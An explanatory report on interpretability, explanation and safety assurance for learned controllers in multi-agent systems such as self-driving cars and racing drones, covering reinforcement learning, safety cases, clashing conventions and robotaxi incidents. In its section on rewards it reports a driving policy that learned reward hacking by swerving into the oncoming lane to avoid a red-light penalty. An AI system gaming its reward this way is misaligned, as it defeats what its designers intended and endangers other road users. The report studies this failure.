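# Explainability and interpretability requirements for learned controllers in safety-critical multi-agent systems

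## Learned controllers that share an environment

A controller, or policy, is the rule that maps what a vehicle or other agent observes to what it does next. For most of the history of automatic control, engineers wrote these rules by hand. A cruise control, for example, compares the measured speed with the set speed and adjusts the throttle. A learned controller acquires its rule through training, either from recordings of skilled operators or by trial and error. The rule is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Several controllers, human or artificial, form a multi-agent system when they act in the same place and each one's actions change the situation of the others, as in road traffic.

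Learned controllers already operate outside simulation. Waymo's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles on public roads with no human at the wheel (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Saab (2025) let Centaur, an AI agent from the European firm Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter through simulated combat beyond visual range. Osborne reports in *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen* that Centaur had learned by trial and error. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced as many as four small drones at once under learned control, at up to 22 metres per second. A five-time Swiss national champion flew in some of the races.

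### The control loop, and two cars at a junction

A controller runs in a loop in which the policy turns the agent's observation into an action, and the action slightly changes the world that the agent observes next. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) fully specify one such policy in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained it in simulation on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and hope to use it on the streets there one day. Ten times a second, the policy receives a list of numbers that gives the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, the positions of the 200 nearest pieces of road, the car's own size and speed, and the next two points on its route. It returns one of 13 steering angles and one of 7 levels of acceleration or braking, for 91 possible actions.

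Two cars approach a junction without lights or signs at the same speed and from the same distance, car A from the south and car B from the east. Each can go or yield. If one goes and the other yields, both get across, one of them a couple of seconds late. If both go, they crash. If both yield, they stop and face the same choice again. In much of continental Europe, a driver at such a junction gives way to traffic from the right, so A ought to yield. The opposite rule would be just as safe if everyone followed it. The rule is therefore a convention, meaning a way of coordinating that works only if the other agents follow it too.

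### Learning from examples and from reward

In imitation learning, engineers record what skilled drivers observed and did, then adjust a network's parameters until its output for each recorded observation is close to the driver's action. Waymo relied heavily on manual driving data in earlier years, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), though its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. The method's weakness is that good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) illustrates this with a single case, in which two versions of one driving network started near the edge of the road. The version trained by imitation steered too little and drifted off. The version trained by trial and error, among copies of itself, slowed down and returned to the lane.

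Reinforcement learning does not need the recordings. The designers define a reward, a number that scores each step, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) use nearly the same notation. The state *s* is the situation at one moment, and the action *a* is what the agent does in it. The reward R(s, a) scores that action in that state. The policy π assigns to each state either one action or a probability for every possible action. A real car never has access to the full state, since a wall or a parked van may hide part of it, so its policy has to work from an observation instead of *s*.

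The Tartu policy earned 0.25 for each route point it reached and small amounts for keeping to its lane and moving forward. It lost reward for hitting a vehicle or the road edge, crossing a red-light line and accelerating harshly. No term concerned giving way. Designers can express what they want only through the reward function, and training tends to produce policies that exploit its gaps, which researchers call reward hacking. On the Tartu map, a red-light line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so a car could avoid the penalty by swinging into the oncoming lane and passing the light there. Sisask and colleagues found this manoeuvre in about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed from later tests in another simulator.

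Reward arrives step by step, while a good action may pay off only later: braking costs a little now and prevents a crash two seconds on. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, in which the discount factor γ, typically a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value function V(s) is the return to expect from state *s* under a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. For the best possible policy, Q satisfies Bellman's equation:

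Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, averaged (the E) over the possible next states. Q-learning turns this into a training procedure. It starts from arbitrary estimates and, after every step, moves the estimate for the action just taken slightly towards the reward received plus γ times the best current estimate for the next state. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q. The Tartu team used a different kind of algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than V predicted.

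Geles and colleagues plotted a racing drone's value function by varying the drone's position across a plane while holding its rivals fixed. The value was lower near the rivals and in the space ahead of them, which they were about to enter.

At the junction, car A's choice comes down to whether Q is higher for going or for yielding. Some rough numbers, with the rewards from Tartu: crossing earns 0.25. If γ is 0.99 for each tenth of a second (an assumed figure), a wait of 2.2 seconds shrinks that to 0.20. The penalty for a collision is C(1 + 0.1v), where *v* is the speed in metres per second and C is a coefficient between 0 and 1, so a crash at 5 metres per second with C at its maximum costs 1.5 and ends the drive. If car B goes with probability *p*, then

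Q(go) = 0.25(1 − p) − 1.5p and Q(yield) = 0.20

and going is the better choice only while *p* stays below about 3 per cent. With C at one half, the threshold rises to 5 per cent. Sisask and colleagues drew C at random for each simulated vehicle and gave it to the network as an input, so that a single network could produce cautious drivers and reckless ones. In either case the answer turns on *p*, and *p* depends on car B's policy.

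### Several agents in one model

One way to handle car B is to treat it as part of car A's environment and train as before. Murphy calls this independent learning. It ignores the fact that B may be learning too. The standard model that keeps the agents apart is the stochastic game, which Shapley (1953) introduced in *Stochastic Games*. In the summary by Kohlberg and Neyman (2015), the game is in some state at each stage, every player chooses an action, and the actions and the state jointly determine each player's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. Its parts are these:

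| Symbol | In words | At the junction |
|---|---|---|
| N = {1, …, n} | the agents | car A and car B |
| S | the possible states | every combination of the two cars' positions and speeds |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent *i* | go or yield |
| P(s, **a**, s′) | the transition rule: the probability that the joint action **a** = (a₁, …, aₙ) leads from state *s* to state *s′* | if both go, a crash is nearly certain |
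| Rᵢ(s, **a**, s′) | the reward to agent *i* for that step | for A, its own progress minus its own penalty for a crash |

Each agent i has a policy πᵢ, and together these form the joint policy π = (π₁, …, πₙ). The transition rule and all the rewards depend on the joint action, so each agent's return depends on the whole joint policy. Geles and colleagues model their drone races as a game of this kind and write a drone's expected return as an average over both its own policy and its opponents' policies. Car A's best policy therefore depends on car B's policy.

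The junction resembles Chicken, a simpler problem from game theory in which two drivers head straight for each other. In Murphy's version, each driver gets 0 if both stay on course and 6 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. Each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other. The junction differs mainly in the payoff when both cars yield, because neither has gained anything yet.

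*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) divides the methods for training several agents into three types. Under fully central control, one program receives every observation and chooses every agent's action. This requires fast, dependable communication, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each car has 91 possible actions, two cars have 8,281 joint actions, and for the 32 vehicles in each of the Tartu team's training scenes the number has 63 digits. In the second type, each agent trains and acts on its own information alone. In the third and most common type, the agents train together but act separately. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) also describes this type as dominant.

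The two cars would be trained in a simulator that holds both cars' positions, speeds and chosen actions. One network, the critic, uses all of this information to estimate the value function. Each car also has its own network, the actor, whose only input is what that car could observe on a real road. After each action, the critic's estimate shows whether the result was better or worse than expected, and the training procedure adjusts the actor accordingly. After training, the actors drive without the critic, so the critic can use information that no car will have on the road. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) takes a wider view and includes anything the agents share during training but not afterwards, such as network parameters or one another's policies.

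In the Tartu simulation, which used self-play, every moving vehicle within a square of 200 by 200 metres ran the same network. The main version gathered the equivalent of 57 years of driving in 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor, all of it with copies of itself. On a real street, other cars may have human drivers or run another company's network, and policies trained by self-play may be unable to coordinate safely with people, according to *SPACeR* (2025).

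### Safety-critical use and opacity

A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. Car A's controller is safety-critical, though the same network would not be if it drove a car in a video game. No controller is safe everywhere, so developers state an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which they intend the system to work, such as road types, weather, speeds and traffic. The Tartu policy's intended domain is one city with a known map. When Sisask and colleagues tried the policy on the synthetic maps of CARLA, a driving simulator, it sometimes stopped halfway round a tight turn even though it had enough room to continue. They suspect its training contained no such turns. They also trained it on perfect information about every nearby vehicle, which no real car has, and they list this as one of the obstacles to deployment.

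A trained network is also opaque, because nobody can tell from looking at it why it acts as it does, even though its developers can read every parameter. The Tartu network has 638,000 parameters, most of them multipliers called weights, and no single one represents yielding to the right. A hand-written rule has parts that mean something by themselves, such as a line that applies the brake when a car approaches from the right within three seconds. A network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as setting negative sums to zero, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. Each weight takes part in many different actions, and its effect on any of them depends on the values of the others.

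How opaque a controller is depends partly on its design. Waymo says it avoids pure end-to-end networks, which turn raw camera pixels directly into steering commands, because of the risk of "black box failures". Its own model also produces intermediate descriptions, such as objects and road layout, which Waymo uses to check the result while the car is driving.

Sisask and colleagues had every weight of their policy network but still needed an experiment to find out whether it used stop lines, which on their map mark where a car on a side road should give way. They built 63 scenes in which two cars, one on the main road and the other behind a stop line, would collide if both kept a constant speed, and let the policy drive both. No cars collided, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, when the car behind the stop line should have. The team then removed the stop lines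 from the cars' observations and reran all the scenes, and the yielding changed in only one. The policy evidently has some way of settling which car goes first, and it seems to depend hardly at all on the stop line. The experiment does not show what it does depend on.

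## How interpretability, explanation and assurance differ

The stop-line experiment gave the Tartu team some evidence that their policy was safe, but did not explain how the policy decided which car went first. It is also possible to explain a controller's decisions well without having any evidence that it is safe. Engineers and regulators have separate terms for explanation and evidence of safety, but they do not all use them in the same way.

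### Transparent models and models explained afterwards

A controller is interpretable if a person can follow how it works from its structure. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, call such a model transparent. Their rough test is whether a person could work out the model's outputs from its inputs in a reasonable time. A cruise control passes easily, but the Tartu network fails because a person doing one multiplication a second would need about a week to go through its 638,000 parameters once, while the network makes ten decisions a second.

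For models that fail the test, researchers turn to analysis after training. Ward and Habli call a model explainable if such analysis shows why it makes its decisions, and they divide the methods into global and local. A global method approximates the whole model with a simpler one, called a surrogate. For the Tartu network, this might be a list of ten if-then rules trained to copy its choices. A local method identifies the inputs that mattered to a single decision. It might show, for instance, that car A braked because of car B's speed.

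These explanations are often approximate, so they vary in faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation is true of the process that produced the behaviour. If the ten rules agree with the network in 95 per cent of situations, they are wrong about the other 5 per cent, and even where they agree they may reach the same action by a different route. Ward and Habli cite research showing that explanations can mislead people even when they match the model closely. One cause is that several quite different explanations can match the model equally well, and the methods provide no way to choose between them.

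Transparency can also apply to part of a system. Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease, built from two neural networks. One turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and the other turns the map into a diagnosis. Neither network is transparent, but clinicians can follow the sequence because they work in the same order. Ward and Habli count this as transparency of the system's logic, though it is limited. A clinician can compare the map with the scan and spot a mistake, but cannot see how the second network got from the map to the diagnosis. Waymo's engineers get a similarly partial view from the object and road descriptions that their model produces.

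Ward and Habli use "interpretability" as the umbrella term for all of this. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aviation, rail and car industries, uses it for a quality of an explanation. An explanation is interpretable if the person who receives it can connect it with what they already know, so even an entirely opaque network can have an interpretable explanation. An explanation is complete if it has enough detail for its purpose and holds in the conditions where that person needs it. Predicting the path of a falling ball, for example, doesn't require an explanation that includes general relativity.

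### Explainability and learning assurance in aviation

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, issued a *Concept Paper* to guide companies that want to use machine learning in aviation. It defines AI explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. An explanation is the information that this capability provides.

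Explainability is a capability of the system, whereas an explanation is something the system provides on a particular occasion. After a crash at the junction, an investigator might want every input and the network's score for each possible action, and have months to study them. A passenger in car A might want "waiting for a car from the right" within a second. Both would be explanations of the same decision, but one could be accurate while the other was wrong or came too late. A single good explanation is therefore weak evidence of explainability. The definition also requires explanations to be reliable, which excludes those that are convincing but false.

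Like Ward and Habli, EASA separates explanations of a whole model from explanations of one output. But EASA calls the first kind "a priori" and the second "post hoc", whereas in Ward and Habli's scheme a surrogate is both global and post hoc. EASA also uses "surrogate" differently, typically for a fast model that stands in for a slow, physics-based simulation, so the surrogate may itself be the opaque network.

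EASA calls the safety side learning assurance. It covers all the planned and systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also perform well on data not used in training (generalisation) and maintain its performance in all foreseeable conditions (robustness).

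This definition doesn't require anyone to know why the model produced a particular output. Its value for safety depends heavily on the list of requirements. The Tartu reward had no term for giving way. If a list of requirements had the same gap, a network could meet every requirement and still fail to give way.

EASA nonetheless calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, and describes explainability without it as "impractical". That is plausible for a pilot, who gains little from a clear account of an unreliable recommendation. It is less plausible for developers, who may need explanations to discover that a model is unreliable. EASA itself wants explainability partly to find errors and bias, and it expects explanation methods to support learning assurance, so each seems to depend on the other.

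These definitions are also provisional for a controller like the Tartu policy. The 2024 guidance left reinforcement learning for later. The next issue, the first to address it, is a proposal that EASA (2026) opened for comment until 12 August.

### Assurance and the safety case

Engineers in other industries use "assurance" more broadly. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019), an international standard, defines it as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. EASA uses the word for the work developers do to produce those grounds. The second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), replaced the 2019 text last December and still centers on claims, argument and evidence.

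The 2019 edition defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain limits, for a given time and under given conditions, with limits on the uncertainty as well. "Car A is safe" does not meet this definition, but a claim with invented figures that does is "With 95 per cent confidence, car A will cut across another car less than once in a million crossings at junctions without traffic lights in Tartu, in daylight, during its first year of service."

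A safety case is the document, or set of documents, that supports such a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The definition it quotes requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the system's safety in one particular use and setting. Its parts would look like this for car A:

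- **Claim:** the statement about cutting across other cars.
- **Argument:** the reasoning that connects the claim to the evidence, usually by breaking it into smaller claims. Car A detects crossing cars in time, its policy yields when it should, and its brakes stop it within the available distance.
- **Evidence:** sensor trials, simulated and real crossings, and brake tests.
- **Context:** the setting in which the claim holds, including the local rule that drivers give way to the right.

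Context sets the scope of a claim, according to *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), which gives the definition of "acceptably secure" as an example. A developer who moved car A to a country with a different priority rule would have to argue the claim again, even if the controller's weights stayed the same.

"Comprehensible" in the definition applies to the argument for safety. A regulator must be able to follow that argument, and can do so without understanding the controller. An argument based on ten million logged crossings is fairly easy to understand and criticise, even if nobody can interpret the network that controlled them.

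Explanations can still serve as evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category called mechanistic evidence for explanations of a model's behaviour, alongside tests, comparisons with other systems and expert judgement. It lists six core references for mechanistic evidence and more than two dozen for testing and other empirical evidence, which suggests that few authors so far base safety arguments on explanations.

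A safety case is an assurance case whose claim concerns safety. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, notes that people often use "safety case" and "safety assurance argumentation" interchangeably. It uses "safety assurance argumentation" for the argument alone and "safety case" for the argument together with the documents it refers to.

### Four controllers for car A

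Four imaginary controllers for car A illustrate the difference between reading a controller and knowing that it is safe. In each case, car B gives way to traffic from the right. Car B arrives from car A's right and has no traffic on its own right, so it goes.

| Case | Car A's controller | Why did it go or yield? | Is it safe at this junction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable and safe | A written rule: give way to any car from the right that is less than three seconds away | The rule gives the reason | Yes, provided tests show that the sensors and brakes can do their part in three seconds |
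| Readable and unsafe | The same rule with "left" in place of "right" | The rule gives the reason | No, because both cars go |
| Opaque, with a proved property | A network that provably never accelerates when a car straight ahead is within ten metres | Unknown | Unknown, because car B comes from the side |
| Opaque and untested | A network fresh from training | Unknown | Unknown |

The two written rules differ by one word, and anyone can read either. The left-hand rule is dangerous because car B gives way to the right, which nobody could learn from reading car A's rule. If every car gave way to the left, the left-hand rule would be the safe one.

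A readable rule can also be unsafe for reasons that a reader can see in the rule itself. In the earlier calculation with the Tartu rewards, going was the better choice for car A as long as the probability that car B would go was below about 3 per cent. This rule fully explains how such a car decides. If the true probability is 2 per cent, the car goes every time and crashes about once in 50 crossings. The explanation is useful because it exposes the fault, but people still need a standard from outside the rule to judge that one crash in 50 is far too many. The rule also relies on the car's estimate of the probability, and reading the rule does not show whether that estimate is accurate.

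Proving that a network has a property does not explain its decisions, because networks that decide in different ways can share that property. One network might yield to car B because of the car's speed and another because of the shadow the car casts on the road, and both could have the proved property. If the property forbids 40 of the Tartu policy's 91 actions in some situation, the proof also does not explain why the network picked a particular action from the remaining 51.

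Proving a property also does not always establish safety. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, give the example of an image classifier that answers "dog" whatever the picture. It is perfectly robust, since no small change to the picture alters its answer, but it is unreliable. Similarly, a car that never moves will never run into anybody, but it would be a serious hazard in the fast lane of a motorway.

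The untested network may handle every junction safely, but it has no assurance. Until somebody tests or analyses it, nobody has grounds for confidence that it will be safe. The Tartu policy is just as opaque, but it has slightly more assurance because its developers have tested it.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Ward and Habli distinguish understanding a system in retrospect, to find out what went wrong, from understanding it in advance, to predict and prevent harm. People who ask for an explanation may want either of these, or may really want to know whether the system is safe.

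To explain why a car made a particular past decision, investigators need a record of what it observed and a test of cause and effect, such as running the decision again with one input changed. Removing the stop lines from the Tartu cars' observations was a test of this kind. A plausible explanation on the car's screen would not be enough, because it might not reflect what caused the decision. Delseny and colleagues noted in 2021 that the field still lacked concrete methods for showing that an explanation of a learned model is correct. They add that after a serious failure, engineers need to know what caused it and how far the fault extends.

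Delseny and colleagues define understanding as the ability to draw inferences about a system's behaviour without experiments. EASA uses a separate term, predictability, for the degree to which someone can make a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state. The natural way to show that someone can predict what a system will do is to record their forecasts beforehand and compare them with what the system does.

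Engineers can forecast a controller's behaviour well without being able to explain it. They can give a copy of the network the same observation and read off its action, or the probability of each action if the policy chooses at random. This shows what car A will do in the next tenth of a second, but not why. To predict further ahead, they also have to predict car B, whose movements will change what car A observes. A local explanation may be a poor guide to future behaviour, since the reason car A braked this morning may not apply tomorrow in the rain.

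Delseny and colleagues argue that a driver who has to take over from an automated system should know what the system does, where its limits lie and what actions are still available. The driver does not need to know the system's internal logic, and studying it could do harm by delaying the driver's reaction.

Deciding whether a system is safe enough takes evidence about how often it causes harm in its operational design domain, and a standard for "enough", which no study of the controller can supply. Dong and colleagues replace the vague term "acceptably safe" with a list of safety requirements, then ask for a separate argument that a system which meets them is safe enough. They describe several standards that such an argument can use. One, from British law, is that the remaining risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, given the cost and effort of reducing it further. French railway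 law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For self-driving cars, researchers have studied targets ranging from as safe as human drivers to a hundred times safer, in measures such as deaths per mile.

The relative importance of these questions depends on the human's role. Delseny and colleagues consider explanations indispensable when a doctor has to accept or reject each automated diagnosis. They expect authorities to allow a fully autonomous system only with strong guarantees about its behaviour across a very wide range of circumstances. Explanations would then be useful mainly after a catastrophic failure, to help investigators find the root cause and engineers work out a fix.

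## What changes when several learned controllers interact

After a crash between two automated cars, investigators might have a faithful explanation of each car's decision and still not know why the cars crashed, because each explanation would cover only one controller and the outcome depends on the controllers' joint policy.

### Policies that depend on one another

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a test from game theory for this dependence. One decision relies on another if nobody can judge a rule for the first without knowing the rule for the second. At the junction, each car's decision relies on the other's. Decisions that rely on each other can have several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent would gain by changing its own policy alone. In one equilibrium car A goes and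 car B yields, and in another the reverse happens. If two companies train their cars separately, car A's policy may come from the first equilibrium and car B's from the second, and then both cars go. Training the cars together avoids this mismatch, but rival companies develop their cars separately.

The dependence also means that changing one controller can make another dangerous. With the Tartu rewards, yielding was worth 0.20 to car A, and going was worth more only if car B's probability of going was below about 3 per cent. Suppose that probability was 2 per cent when car A was trained, so that going was worth 0.215. An update from car B's company then raises it to 10 per cent. Going is now worth only 0.075, but car A's parameters have not changed, so its network still estimates that value at 0.215 and the car still goes. Its crash rate at such crossings rises from one in fifty to one in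 ten. An engineer who examined only car A before and after the update would find the same network and the same explanation.

Liu and colleagues note that when agents learn at the same time, each one's picture of its situation becomes unstable. This problem is constant during training, while on the road the changes come in steps, and a single update can reach a whole fleet. On 20 November 2026, Waymo recalled its robotaxis over their handling of closed freeway lanes and of junctions where a person directs traffic. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the remedy was a software update. After the update, other companies' cars will meet a different Waymo policy in those places, even if their own software stays the same.

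### Hidden information and intentions

Each controller acts on its own observations, and two cars can observe the same event differently. Suppose two cars approaching a junction follow the rule that the first to arrive goes first, but each detects the other's arrival 0.2 seconds late. If they arrive 0.1 seconds apart, the second car has not yet detected the first when it reaches the junction, so both register themselves as first and go. Each has applied the rule correctly to the information it had, so someone reading only one car's log would find nothing wrong with its decision.

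Observations also leave out what others are about to do. In the drone races, cameras around the arena gave every learned controller the position and speed of all its rivals, but not their plans. Geles and colleagues gave the network a memory so it could estimate the rivals' intentions from their recent movements. A drone with this memory can receive the same observation at two different moments and act differently, so an explanation that lists only the current inputs may omit the cause of the action.

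People who meet an automated car have a similar difficulty. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in which three people died. A bystander's video shows the car inching forward without clearing the road. Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to get out of the way, according to CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self-driving cars in emergencies*. That may be true, but the ambulance crew could see only a car in their path. A police officer got in and drove it away. The delay did not significantly hinder the response, according to The Texas Tribune's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026).

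The cars can also fail to follow people's directions. Austin police lieutenant William White said that automated vehicles were complying more with traffic signals than with officers' directions, according to The Austin Chronicle. City staff had expected the company to keep its cars out of an area of about 1,000 feet around the shooting, but the company closed a much smaller area and did so late.

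### Two conventions at one junction

Suppose that cars in fleet A let the car on their right go first, while cars in fleet B let the first arrival go first. When two fleet A cars meet at right angles, exactly one has the other on its right, so that one waits and the other goes. When two fleet B cars meet, one has arrived first (leaving aside ties and late detection), so again only one goes. The company running each fleet therefore sees no conflict among its own cars.

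Now let one car from each fleet meet. Either car is equally likely to be the one on the right and equally likely to arrive first, and the side has no bearing on the order of arrival. That gives four equally likely cases:

| Car A's position | Car A arrives | Car A | Car B | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On car B's right | First | Goes | Waits | Resolved | 25% |
| On car B's right | Second | Goes | Goes | Both go | 25% |
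| On car B's left | First | Waits | Waits | Both wait | 25% |
| On car B's left | Second | Waits | Goes | Resolved | 25% |

The meeting resolves only when both rules give the same car priority, which happens half the time. If the car on the right arrived first in 90 per cent of meetings, the rules would conflict in only 10 per cent.

When both cars wait, waiting longer does not help, because car B still arrived second and car A still has a car on its right. Each company could add a time limit after which a waiting car sets off anyway. But if both choose three seconds, two cars that stopped at nearly the same moment will also set off at nearly the same moment. Emergency braking could prevent some of the crashes that happen when both cars go, though it might leave the cars facing each other in the middle of the junction.

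How often both cars go depends on the mix of cars in the city. If each fleet has half of the cars and they meet at random, half of all meetings are mixed, and both cars go in 12.5 per cent of all meetings. If fleet B has only a tenth of the cars, 18 per cent of meetings are mixed, and both cars go in 4.5 per cent of all meetings. Before fleet B arrived, the figure was zero, and any safety evidence fleet A's company collected then would have been accurate.

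Each rule fits in one sentence, anyone can understand it, and it is safe in its own fleet, yet the two are unsafe together. The explanations on the cars' screens would not reveal the problem. Car A's might read "waiting for a car from the right" and car B's "waiting for the car that arrived first", which would both be true without explaining why nobody was moving. Readable rules have an advantage over two opaque networks because someone could compare them and find the conflict in a few minutes. But that person would need both rules, which belong to different companies.

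### Partners from a different training run

Learned controllers can adopt conventions that nobody chose. Agents that train with copies of themselves need to agree only with those copies, so any convention that works among them is enough. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) calls these conventions "arbitrary handshakes" and notes that they differ even between training runs of the same algorithm. Two companies could therefore use the same training code and reward and still produce cars that cannot coordinate at a junction. Researchers test how far an agent depends on its training partners through cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately (*Expected Return Symmetries*, 2025).

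*OvercookedV2* (2025) gives an example from a simulated kitchen where agents prepare and deliver dishes together. Agents trained with copies of themselves learned to signal by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, the signal failed, and the agents stopped completely or kept delivering the wrong recipe.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that uses the symmetries of a task to train agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. For example, "give way to the right" and "give way to the left" are mirror images, so an agent has no reason to expect a new partner to choose one over the other. In other-play, the agent trains with partners whose view of the task may be mirrored, so a rule that depends on left and right fails in half of those meetings. "First arrival goes first" is the same in a mirror,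 so it would still work. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, the method raised scores with independently trained partners. Early results with human players were also better.

However, *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that methods of this kind fail with partners who use a specialised convention. At the junction, for example, other-play might well lead to fleet B's rule. Even if that rule works best with strangers in general, in half of the fleets' meetings it would clash with fleet A's rule of giving way to the right.

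One remedy is to give the agents the convention in advance, much as a highway code does for human drivers. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) had language models write policies as computer code and improve them through self-play. These policies achieved the best results so far with unfamiliar partners in the cooperative games OvercookedV2 and Yokai. For Hanabi, the team also described human players' conventions to the agents in plain language, and the resulting policies outperformed earlier methods when paired with a bot called Will-Hanabi. In these games, though, all players share one score, and a misunderstanding does no harm beyond lowering it.

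### Racing against copies and strangers

The same problem arises in drone racing, where misunderstandings can destroy hardware. Geles and colleagues trained controllers in several ways and compared them in 64,000 simulated four-drone races, with opponents trained by every method. They also raced each controller against copies of itself. Race completion is the share of the 21 gates that a drone passes before it crashes or finishes.

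| Training | Average lap | In mixed races | Against three copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without seeing rivals | 4.93 s | Fails to finish most races | 85% chance of a collision at the first gate |
| Four drones learning together | 5.02 s | Fewer crashes, but brittle with unfamiliar rivals | About 60% completion |
| Against its own earlier versions | 5.06 s | About 80% completion | About 90% completion |
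| League play | 4.96 s | Highest completion | About 90% completion |

The four drones that learned together avoided one another almost perfectly because they had learned different, compatible racing lines. When each drone raced copies of itself, the completion rate fell to about 60 per cent, even though its network had not changed. Someone could have correctly explained how a drone avoided its original partners and still wrongly predicted how it would perform against copies of itself.

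League play exposes a drone to more varied behaviour. Three-quarters of the time, it trained against earlier versions of itself. Its other opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies, some of which had trained alone and ignored other drones. In races against copies of themselves, with up to eight drones on the track, league-play drones crashed in an average of 23.3 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for drones trained alone. But with eight drones, twice as many as in training, the completion rate fell to 56 per cent.

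Many opponents in the simulated races had the same kinds of training as those in the league, so the human champion was a better test of how the drones would handle an unfamiliar opponent. In five one-against-one races, the drone completed every race and the pilot completed 53 per cent on average. In four races against three drones, average completion was 92 per cent for the drones and 58 per cent for the pilot. The only contact between human and drone occurred in a one-against-one race. These results are encouraging, but they come from one pilot in nine races, and the pilot was usually behind the drones, so they had less to avoid.

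Geles and colleagues plotted the value function at four moments of a real overtaking manoeuvre, and the low-value regions moved with the rivals. They interpret this as anticipation of collisions and suggest that such plots could help to establish responsibility after an accident. The plots show that the network had learned to do more than react to nearby objects. But they come from the critic, not from the actor, which flies the drone. The critic's estimates also depend on the opponents in training. If a drone's training partners always left the gap on the right free, its critic could assign that gap a high value even when a copy of the drone was about to fly into it.

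### Robotaxi stand-offs

Cars from different companies have blocked one another on public roads, although the accounts come from blogs and trade outlets and do not establish the causes. In October 2026, a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab came to a standstill on a narrow Austin street with parked cars on both sides. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) calls it the first three-way showdown on film. *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, cites the person who filmed it as saying that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly reversed to make room, and the deadlock continued. The article blames the lack of any means for the companies' cars to negotiate priority, but quotes no company and no vehicle data. Incompatible conventions could explain the video, as could a delay in getting remote help.

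In Austin in November, a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and left a Cybercab stuck between two Waymos (Alvarez, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, 2026). An explanation of the stand-off would need to cover both why the first Waymo took the wrong lane and why none of the three cars backed out.

### Faults shared by a whole fleet

Cars that run the same policy follow the same conventions, but they also share the policy's faults. The drones that had trained alone crashed at the first gate because all four took the same racing line. In San Francisco, a driver filmed 23 Waymos queuing behind a van. According to *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026), the van had apparently parked in their lane, and a double solid line kept them from passing it. Staying behind such a line is reasonable for any one car, but among 23 human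 drivers, somebody would probably have crossed it.

Average failure rates don't show this kind of risk. In a fleet of 100 cars, each car might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in the road on a given evening. If the faults are independent, one car stops about every ten evenings. If all the cars share one fault, all 100 stop together about once in 1,000 evenings. The rate per car is the same, but a city can deal with one stopped car far more easily than with a hundred. A safety claim about crossings or miles driven by a single car would not reflect this difference.

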